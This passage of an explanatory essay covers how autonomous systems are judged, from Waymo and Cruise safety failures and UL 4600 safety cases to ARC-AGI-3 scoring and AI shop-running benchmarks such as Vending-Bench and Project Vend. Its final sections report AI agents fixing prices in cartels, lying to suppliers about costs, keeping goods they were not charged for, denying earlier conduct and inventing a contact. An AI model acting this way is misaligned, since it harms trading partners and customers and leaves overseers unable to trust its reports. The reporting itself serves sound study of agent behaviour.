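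Pickford's figure still points to a real difference. A driver who is fined can behave differently the next morning, while a Waymo repeats the mistake until engineers find the cause. Once they do, they can correct every car in the fleet within days, which no school district can do with human drivers.

### Blackouts, floods and closed lanes

In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some Waymo cars stalled in the streets. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) lists the episode among the company's troubles. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that the answers came slowly, and the waiting cars held up traffic.

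Here the operating conditions were wrong, because the procedure worked for one broken light but not for hundreds on the same evening. The crash rate doesn't capture this kind of failure, since a car stopped in a junction is unlikely to injure anyone directly. As with the warehouse robots in the narrow aisle, the problem appeared only when many machines did the same sensible thing at once.

Floods exposed another gap in the operating conditions. CBS News reports that Waymo suspended service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets. A car had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio, which led to a recall, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Suspending service is the quickest fix, but a weather forecast alone can't show whether a whole city is fit to drive in. Rain may be acceptable on one street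 while the next underpass is flooded, so the car has to detect when it is about to leave its operating conditions.

Self-driving cars can still fail to meet a requirement after engineers have identified it, as Waymo's cars did at road works. In April and May 2026, they failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. The company stopped freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. It resumed freeway driving in July, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

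California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesman said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The restriction stays until Waymo shows it has corrected the faults. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The company said the encounters in the Route 101 construction zones involved no injuries or collisions. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found from federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling at the time.

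In the spring, one could say that Waymo had misjudged which operating conditions its cars could handle. By November, everyone knew the cars had to stay out of closed lanes, but they still drove in. Extending a definition shows engineers what else to test, but the car may keep failing the extended test. The DMV applied a safety constraint that doesn't require a crash. It acted because people working in the closed lanes were in danger, although none had been hurt.

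On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, 2026). One was for closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had no remedy for it yet. The other followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then blocked its view of the officer. The requirement to obey hand signals had apparently not covered that situation. The recalls applied to all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

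### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to about 7 miles an hour.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm published its findings in January 2024 with a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision on the side of the car. The car was programmed to pull over after such a collision, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. This rule is usually sound, because a car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind, but it didn't account for a person under the car. A camera had picked up the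 woman's legs, but the software didn't classify or track them. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise's engineers had written the safety constraint as an action, pulling over, that usually limits harm. When pulling over caused harm instead, nothing in the software overrode it. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that the car would stay where it was in such cases.

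A crash rate captures very little of this. A count that ignores fault would record one serious-injury crash, just as it would have if the car had stayed still after hitting her. An analyst who considered fault might put most of the blame on the human driver, who had hit her first. Neither method separates the dragging, which a better rule would have prevented, from the rest of the event.

Cruise first described the crash without mentioning the dragging. Quinn Emanuel concluded that staff had meant to inform the regulators by showing them a video, but that connection problems disrupted at least one showing and nobody pointed out what the car did after it stopped. Regulators need to know how a requirement failed before they can revise it. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had misrepresented safety information. According to a paper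 from the California State Assembly, the suspension covered both the deployment permit and the permit to test without a driver.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

Many engineers would say that none of this counts against operational definitions. If a car passes stopped school buses, they add a requirement covering school buses and test again. Their main tool for doing this systematically is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Nuclear power and the railways used safety cases long before self-driving cars did.

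A safety case starts from a broad claim, such as that the cars are acceptably safe on Austin's streets, and divides it into narrower ones until evidence can support each. For school buses, the chain might run as follows:

1. The car detects a stopped bus and its signals, in sunlight, rain and darkness.
2. It stays stopped until the signals are off, even if another rule tells it to move.
3. If it asks a remote worker, the answer is reliable.
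4. If any of this fails in service, the company finds out quickly.

Simulations, track tests and road data can support the first two claims. The third requires testing the staff and the screens they use. Waymo's recall dealt with the second claim, and the third failed in the incident of 12 January.

UL 4600, a voluntary standard that the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University was the main author of the original draft. The standard lists many hazards, design errors and unusual situations for developers to consider, and it requires an independent assessment of the safety case. It doesn't prescribe particular tests or a pass mark.

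The standard also uses safety performance indicators to check the argument against what happens on the road. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to one claim in the case. A company might attach "fewer than one illegal pass in 100,000 encounters with stopped buses" to the second claim above. If the fleet exceeds the limit, the claim is false as written, and the company has to fix the car, the argument or both. Such indicators can reveal a problem much sooner than crash rates because the company doesn't have to wait for an injury. Waymo's engineers did something similar in October 2025 when they investigated the rise in bus violations.

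A safety case is a good answer to the objection that operational definitions are too crude, because it can contain hundreds of measures, each with its own threshold and conditions, and can require the company to revise them. But people still write the claims, choose the limits and decide when a surprise requires a new claim. The one-in-100,000 limit is one such choice, and Austin's school district would reject it.

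A safety case can also be wrong in ways its indicators don't detect. If nobody had considered that a person might be under a car, no indicator would have measured how often Cruise's cars moved with someone underneath. The general claim that the company will detect unexpected events has to cover such cases, and that claim is the hardest to support with evidence.

### Whether the list can ever be complete

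Statistics can give a rough idea of how much is missing. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a simple estimate of the chance that the next item in a sample will be of a kind not seen before:

chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of items.

If a company has sorted 200 incidents into types and 30 of those types have occurred only once, the chance that the next incident is of a new type is about 30/200, or 15%. This number falls as the company's list becomes more complete. The estimate assumes that the next incident comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones, which is no longer true when the company starts driving in a new city. It also depends on how finely people sort the incidents. For example, a flooded street and a flooded underpass could count as one type or two.

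How fast engineers can reduce the rate of surprises depends on how many kinds there are. Suppose one city has ten kinds, each arising once in a million miles, and another has 10,000 kinds, each arising once in a billion miles. In either city, a car meets a surprise once every 100,000 miles on average. Fixing ten kinds would eliminate surprises in the first city but reduce their rate by only 0.1% in the second. Koopman made this argument about self-driving cars in 2018, calling the problem the heavy tail. A surprise that arises once in a billion miles had only about a 24% chance of occurring in Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles.

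Even a complete list of rules would leave open which rule takes priority when two conflict. The school-bus fault and the dragging in San Francisco both came from rules that were right in most situations. A list of 200 rules contains 19,900 pairs. Most of these never conflict, but engineers have to find the ones that do, and a change elsewhere in the software can create new conflicts. In July 2025, NHTSA closed an earlier investigation of Waymo that had covered collisions with gates and chains, among other things. It cited two recalls among its reasons, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). The release that caused the school-bus fault came out in August.

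Governments also add requirements. California rules adopted in April 2026 let emergency officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter, according to The Robot Report. Engineers could not have tested a car against this requirement in 2020 because it didn't exist yet.

An alternative is to replace the list with a general standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 calls for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. NHTSA applied a similar standard after a Waymo struck a child near a Santa Monica school at drop-off time in January 2026, causing minor injuries. It opened an investigation into whether the car had used "appropriate caution" given the place and time. Waymo replied that the car had braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit her, and that, according to its model, an attentive human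 driver would have hit her at about 14. Those figures describe the car's response after she appeared, but NHTSA's investigation also covers whether the car should have been going more slowly before that.

A general standard of this kind applies to every situation, including floods, fireworks and ones nobody has imagined. But it isn't an operational definition, because it includes no procedure for measuring caution. Any such procedure, for example checking the car's speed against a maximum near schools at certain hours, becomes another entry on the list and can miss a school fair on a Saturday.

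The list of requirements therefore can't be complete for streets that stay open to everyone, though it can be good enough to run a taxi service. Waymo can also shorten the list by avoiding freeways or flooded districts, as it has done temporarily. Where it still drives, it relies on bus cameras, monitoring staff, school officials and regulators to find the missing requirements.

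## ARC-AGI-3 and tasks whose goal is not stated

A system more capable than Waymo's might work out for itself what an unfamiliar situation requires. Engineers can't measure that ability by testing the system on a task it has prepared for, even if it does well.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argued that developers can make a program skilled at almost any single task, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. For example, a program could store a good move for every situation it has met in a video game and, in a new situation, use the move stored for the most similar one. With enough stored situations, it could play that game very well and still be useless at another. Chollet's real example was OpenAI Five, which learned the game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When the public was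 allowed to play against it, it took only days for people who weren't champions to find reliable ways to win.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a program. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, using abilities that also help with other things, while a chess program may have no other abilities.

Chollet accepts task scores when people only want the system to do the specified task. By that standard, Amazon can judge its stowing robot by how well it stows items. He considers such scores inadequate when a system has to handle situations its developers didn't foresee or move to other tasks without their help.

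### Chollet's formula

Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. A system counts as more intelligent if it reaches the same skill with less built-in knowledge and less experience, and if the tasks differ more from what it trained on. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in the range.

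- Value is a weight that people choose, so that they can combine scores from different tasks.
- Skill is a performance level, usually the one people consider sufficient, like Molina's P_suf.
- Difficulty is how far a solution has to go beyond what worked in training. Suppose a program learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that numbers above zero are true, and it fails if the test then includes −0.1 and the right answer is "true".
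- Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. A slow learner needs some of it repeatedly, and each repetition counts.

Chollet expresses the last three as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a game, where value and skill are both 1 and difficulty is 0.6. Both start with 10% of the solution. The first needs experience of 0.5 and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The second needs 1.1 and scores 0.6/(0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. A third system plays just as well, but its developers built in 90% of the solution. At most 10% is left for it to work out, so its difficulty is at most 0.1. If it needs experience of 0.1, it scores at most 0.1/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.1.

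Nobody can apply this formula directly to a robot or a language model, because there is no general method for finding the length of the shortest program. Bridgman would have called it a definition without a usable operation. Chollet meant the formula mainly as a guide to designing tests. He limits it to tasks that matter to people, so he rejects universal intelligence, the attempt to score every system on one absolute scale.

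### Games without instructions

Chollet published his first set of test puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. He later founded the ARC Prize Foundation with Mike Knoop to develop the tests and run competitions.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that AI models' scores on the older puzzles are partly the result of developers training them on similar material, deliberately or not. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example from a test of Google's Gemini 3. The model's reasoning used the puzzles' usual code for colours, in which 3 means green, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code or the name of the test. The model had probably seen a good deal of ARC material in training.

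ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and relied on basic ideas, for example that objects persist and can bump into one another. Each game has several levels, beginning with an easy introduction, and later levels require the player to combine what it has learned.

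The designers also checked that each game was new. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. This check makes practical use of program length, which Chollet's formula uses in theory.

The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and withheld 110 harder ones. It uses 55 of these, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and the other 55 for its competition. *Schema* (2026), a paper on an agent that plays the games, uses only the public ones because the foundation doesn't release the others for general academic use.

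### The human baseline and the score

The foundation recorded 486 members of the public playing candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the test only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it. A typical person may well fail some of the games.

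To set the baseline for a level, the foundation ranks the players who finished it by their number of actions and takes the middle one. If two players share the middle, it takes the one who used more. If the baseline is h actions and the AI needs a actions, then

level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 115%.

The foundation weights each level by its number, so that in a game with five levels the last counts five times as much as the first. Suppose an AI completes three of the five:

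| Level | Baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 | 36% | 3 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | not reached | 0% | 5 | 0 |

The game score is 2.58/15, or about 17%. It could not have exceeded 6/15, or 40%, however quickly the AI had finished the first three levels. The total score is the average of the game scores.

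Squaring penalizes trial and error heavily. An AI that needs ten times as many actions as the human baseline would get 1% for the level. In official tests it would not get even that, because the foundation saves money by stopping the AI at five times the baseline number of actions.

ARC-AGI-3 uses the action count to measure experience in Chollet's formula. The count leaves out computing time and money, since a model can run for any length of time between moves. The foundation also treats risk as part of the action count, reasoning that a player who makes fewer moves meets fewer hazards. This is reasonable in a game, but it removes the separate safety limit that a car or a warehouse robot needs.

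Prior knowledge is harder to control. The foundation keeps most games secret and tries to discount systems prepared specially for the test, but it reaches commercial models through their developers' APIs and can't see what they were trained on. A developer could generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. The model would then need few actions in a new game partly because of that training.

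The foundation has already changed the measure once. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that at launch, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players, and an AI got no extra credit for beating it. Under those rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 0.37%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. In the foundation's rescored table of April 2026, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50%, and Gemini has 0.40%. Differences this small mean little, but the change in order shows that the choice of baseline can affect which model comes first.

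### From 0.5% to 99.9%

Scores rose very quickly after that. All of these are from the semi-private games.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Official test at launch | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Official test | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | OpenAI's own context management | 99.9% |

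ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the model was tested at only one reasoning setting because the testing window was short, so 30.16% may not be its best score. Later models cannot improve much on a score of 99.9%.

The two Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 98.6% with OpenAI's context management and the model's highest reasoning setting. In that configuration, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once leading models understand how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

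People are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

### Measuring the model or the system

The harness is the software around a model that passes it the state of the game and controls what the model can remember. OpenAI objected to the benchmark's official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and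 the model produced a sixth as much output.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used the same approach for every company to keep the comparison fair. There was also a dispute about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude. If it had, part of Opus 5's lead in July came from the interface.

By September ARC Prize was reporting results from two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own features, which for Astra means keeping its hidden reasoning and condensing long conversations. The choice of harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. Across reasoning settings, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% on the Provider Adapter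 harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning switched off in OpenAI's adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points.

TNW also corrects its own published comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the official harness, so the comparable figure for Astra is 62.7%. That is still eight times Sol's score and twice Opus 5's, so the new harness can't account for all of the improvement.

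Both Astra scores measure the model together with a form of memory, which was very limited for the lower score and designed by Astra's developers for the higher one. The human players remembered what they had been thinking from one move to the next, so in this respect the higher score is the fairer comparison with people. It is less useful for comparing companies, because each would use its own software, and ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's software preserves. The higher score, 99.9%, is more relevant to a customer who will use Astra with that software.

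Some harnesses contain much of the solution. The foundation had researchers build harnesses while looking at three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in one game but stayed at 0% in another. The researchers' insight into certain kinds of game had evidently helped, and Chollet would count that insight as prior knowledge. According to ARC Prize, OpenAI's adapter only manages memory and contains no strategies for the games, so this objection applies to it much less.

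Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with the official 30.16%. The two scores probably aren't comparable, because the company's is self-reported and outsiders normally have access only to the easier public games. Still, the claim suggests that Astra isn't the only model that scores lower under the official conditions.

The low scores at launch may therefore have exaggerated the gap between AI and people. *DiG-bench* (2026) provides further evidence. It rewrote five of the public games to use short strings of text instead of grids, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the models. Part of the original gap may have come from reading pictures and reasoning about space rather than from discovering rules. This evidence is limited because it covers only five games, and some of the puzzles depend too much on space to translate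 exactly.

### Inferring a goal and choosing one

The foundation says ARC-AGI-3 tests four abilities: exploration, modelling, planning and "goal-setting". It describes goal-setting as identifying "interesting or desirable future states" without explicit instructions. The scoring is narrower, because a designer has decided what counts as winning each level and a player earns points only by winning. The prompt in the foundation's paper included the words "Your goal is to win". According to OpenAI, the game also shows which level the player has reached, so a model can tell when it has succeeded.

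A player that ignored the puzzle and arranged the coloured blocks into a symmetrical pattern would score zero, even though it had chosen a goal and might have achieved it very efficiently. Inferring the designer's goal is like being a new employee who works out what a vague manager wants. An employee who chooses their own goal decides what is worth doing, and the manager's checklist may be no use for judging the result.

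ARC-AGI-3 is still a bounded task because the foundation chose the goal, the measure, the range of games and the limit on actions, and kept them fixed during each test. It withheld only the description of the goal. Chollet's formula is limited in the same way, since he assumes that a system is trying to do well at its tasks, and he doesn't model why it should.

Inferring an unstated goal is still a useful ability, but a game gives much clearer feedback than a street. ARC-AGI-3 signals when a player has completed a level, whereas a Waymo that drove past a school bus got no signal that it had broken a rule. A high score is evidence that a system can discover rules when success is visible and mistakes do little harm. It is much weaker evidence that the system would discover a requirement when nobody tells it that it has broken one.

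### Whether the result means AGI

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. After ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores on it would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores improved rapidly within six months of the launch.

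ARC Prize responded that Astra is meaningful progress towards generalisation, but "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It said the games have fixed rules and goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize had made a stronger claim for the games in May, when its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* stated that they make the same demands on agents as real-world tasks: novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation.

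OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further than ARC Prize. At Astra's launch he suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, adding "I think it might be about this model". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* contrasts this with the view of independent researchers who attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence. That criticism doesn't fit ARC-AGI-3 very well, since the two harnesses ARC Prize describes differ in memory, not in prompts.

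Brockman's reading is weak for a different reason. Even ARC Prize's own definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, but the semi-private set contains only 55 short games that share a format and a small set of controls. ARC Prize now wants its next tests to cover open-ended innovation. It will then have to score systems that generate their own goals, so it won't be able to count the moves to a goal that a designer chose in advance.

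## AI agents that run a shop

Unlike the designers of ARC-AGI-3, who knew what a player had to do to win each level, someone who tells an AI agent to make money from a vending machine knows only how to measure success. The agent has to decide what to sell, where to buy it, how much to charge and whether to try something new, and each decision creates further tasks.

### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending machine business. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems. Their agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate the machine and has 12 slots to fill with products. It can search the web, send emails, check its balance and keep notes. A second program does the physical jobs, such as restocking, setting prices and collecting cash. To buy goods, the agent finds a real wholesaler online and emails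 an order. A language model then writes the wholesaler's reply, using facts about the company.

A formula simulates the customers, and the agent has to discover how they behave by trading. For each product, a language model sets a reference price, the daily sales at that price and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, charging 10% more than the reference price cuts sales by 20%. The program then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety of products, and adds random noise.

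A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was net worth, meaning cash in hand, cash still in the machine and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs. One person, who knew nothing about the task beforehand, played once for five hours.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
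| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The models' results varied widely between runs, and even Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run. The breakdowns usually began with a small mistake about deliveries. The agent tried to restock on the morning an order was due, but the goods came later that day. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. Sonnet announced that the business had closed, and when it was still being charged the $2 fee, it tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI.

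In another run, Sonnet blamed poor sales on the machine's location and began looking into permits for a new site, when the real problem was that it hadn't stocked the machine properly. Finding a better location is a good task for a shopkeeper, but Sonnet chose it because it had misdiagnosed the problem. A reader can tell from the final net worth that the run went badly, but can't tell why.

The limit on messages also meant that the players traded for different lengths of time, 67 days for the human and roughly 107 on average for o3-mini. o3-mini made a larger profit ($407 against $344), so it ranks higher on final net worth, but it made less per day (about $3.80 against about $5.10).

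Counting unsold stock in net worth also affected the ranking. Sonnet's run with the highest net worth didn't have the most cash. In that run, Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from its own storage, which Backlund and Petersson considered a sign of mismanagement.

### Scores over a full year

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* removed both problems by giving every agent a simulated year and counting only its bank balance at the end. It also made the business harder to run. Some suppliers overcharge or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries arrive late, companies close, and customers demand refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The instructions tell the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance".

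The results below come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September.

| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |

The best score has nearly doubled since February, when Claude Opus 4.6 led with about $8,000. Andon Labs gives a spread across runs of $1,074 either side of the average for Astra and $2,094 for Opus 5, so Opus 5's $245 lead over Opus 4.7 means very little.

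The balance also leaves out the cost of the model. A simulated year costs $810 in OpenAI fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. Deducting these fees reduces Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381. Sol may well be the better choice for someone who wants to run many machines, because it needs much less money up front.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites the test developers' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times Astra's balance. The developers calculated this figure for the simulated market rather than having a person play for a year.

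### Project Vend's first month

Anthropic, which develops Claude, tried the same idea with real goods in *Project Vend*. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude's instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers and to keep its balance from falling below zero, which would make it bankrupt. Staff nicknamed the agent Claudius and told it that it could sell more than the usual office snacks. Andon Labs restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and played the part of the wholesaler. The customers were Anthropic employees, who made requests over Slack, a workplace messaging service.

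Claudius was good at finding things. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers. After an employee suggested it, Claudius started a service for ordering unusual items in advance. Another employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others made similar requests. Claudius began offering what it called "specialty metal items".

Its pricing was much worse. It quoted prices for the cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind, though the six cans cost $15 online. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept charging it after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It raised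 a price in response to demand only once, for citrus fruit, from $2.50 to $2.95.

Employees also talked Claudius into handing out numerous discount codes, which it let people apply to prices it had already quoted. It gave away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the codes, but was offering them again within days. The shop lost money, and the steepest fall in its value came from a large purchase of metal cubes.

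On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, who didn't exist. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius sent a series of emails to Anthropic's security staff. It eventually noted that it was April Fool's Day and recorded a fictitious meeting at which security explained that somebody had modified Claudius as a joke. It then went back to running the shop. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or why it ended.

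Many of these failures could have happened with little effect on the shop's balance. For instance, a promise to deliver in person costs the shop nothing, but it would worry anyone who depended on the agent.

### The second phase and later shops

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase with better results. The company switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It gave Claudius a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a display of what each item in stock had cost. A person still had to make the purchases. Claudius had to check the cost and delivery time before replying to a request for a new product, which made its prices higher and its promises more realistic. A second agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom clothing and other merchandise.

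The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The company doesn't give a total profit in its account, but it quotes a message listing the agents' revenue as $2,649 against a quarterly target of $15,000.

Some types of tungsten cube became profitable too. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine so that it could put logos on the cubes itself. Stocking the cubes was a reasonable response to demand, and the loss in the first phase came from setting prices without checking costs. The shop's balance combined the two decisions, which made the cubes look like a silly idea that customers had talked Claudius into. Claudius also doesn't deserve all the credit for the later profit, since people bought the machine and redesigned the agent's tools.

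The shop did worse with less friendly customers when Anthropic let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the system in their newsroom. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agent there began with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

Andon Labs had meanwhile put agents in charge of vending machines at other companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines, with sales of more than $14,000. In April 2026 the company opened a shop on Union Street in San Francisco, run by an agent called Luna, with a budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease. The shop's first-year accounts will include setup costs, so they will be a poor guide to how well Luna runs it.

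Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* leaves even the type of business to the agent. Models think of their own business ideas, set them up with real websites and compete to make the most profit. By December 2026 the early results included these:

| Business | Sales | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibit Volume | 0 | −$18 |
| Tacky & Bright | 0 | −$95 |
| Rescheck Desk | 4 | −$134 |
| Santa Picked Up | 4 | −$177 |
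| Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | −$503 |

Exhibit Volume ranks first of the five although it hasn't sold anything, and an agent that had done nothing would have beaten them all. New businesses usually lose money at first, so ranking them this early mostly rewards spending as little as possible.

### When agents compete

In Vending-Bench Arena, each agent runs its own vending machine at the same location. The agents can email one another, trade and send money, but each is scored separately. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on prices with its rivals, which raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent them to expensive suppliers and denied it several simulated months later.

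In a July 2026 contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed gives the final balances as about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. The agent that broke the agreement therefore came first, though not by much. (Vending Times names Opus 5 as the winner with $11,182, but that was its average when it played alone.)

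Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 planning to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations that Andon Labs ran internally, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs.

In the September tests, none of the three new models (Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7) colluded. Opus 5 had suggested or joined price-fixing in all six of its arena games. Opus 5.5 considered it roughly 30 times and rejected it each time. But all three new models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda when it told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. On 1,000 sodas, that lie would add $350 to the balance. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for and sold stock that it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. Andon Labs counted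 a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed that it had invented the number, since models also misremember prices.

The company reports this conduct but doesn't lower the score for it, so a dollar earned by lying counts the same as a dollar earned by choosing better snacks.

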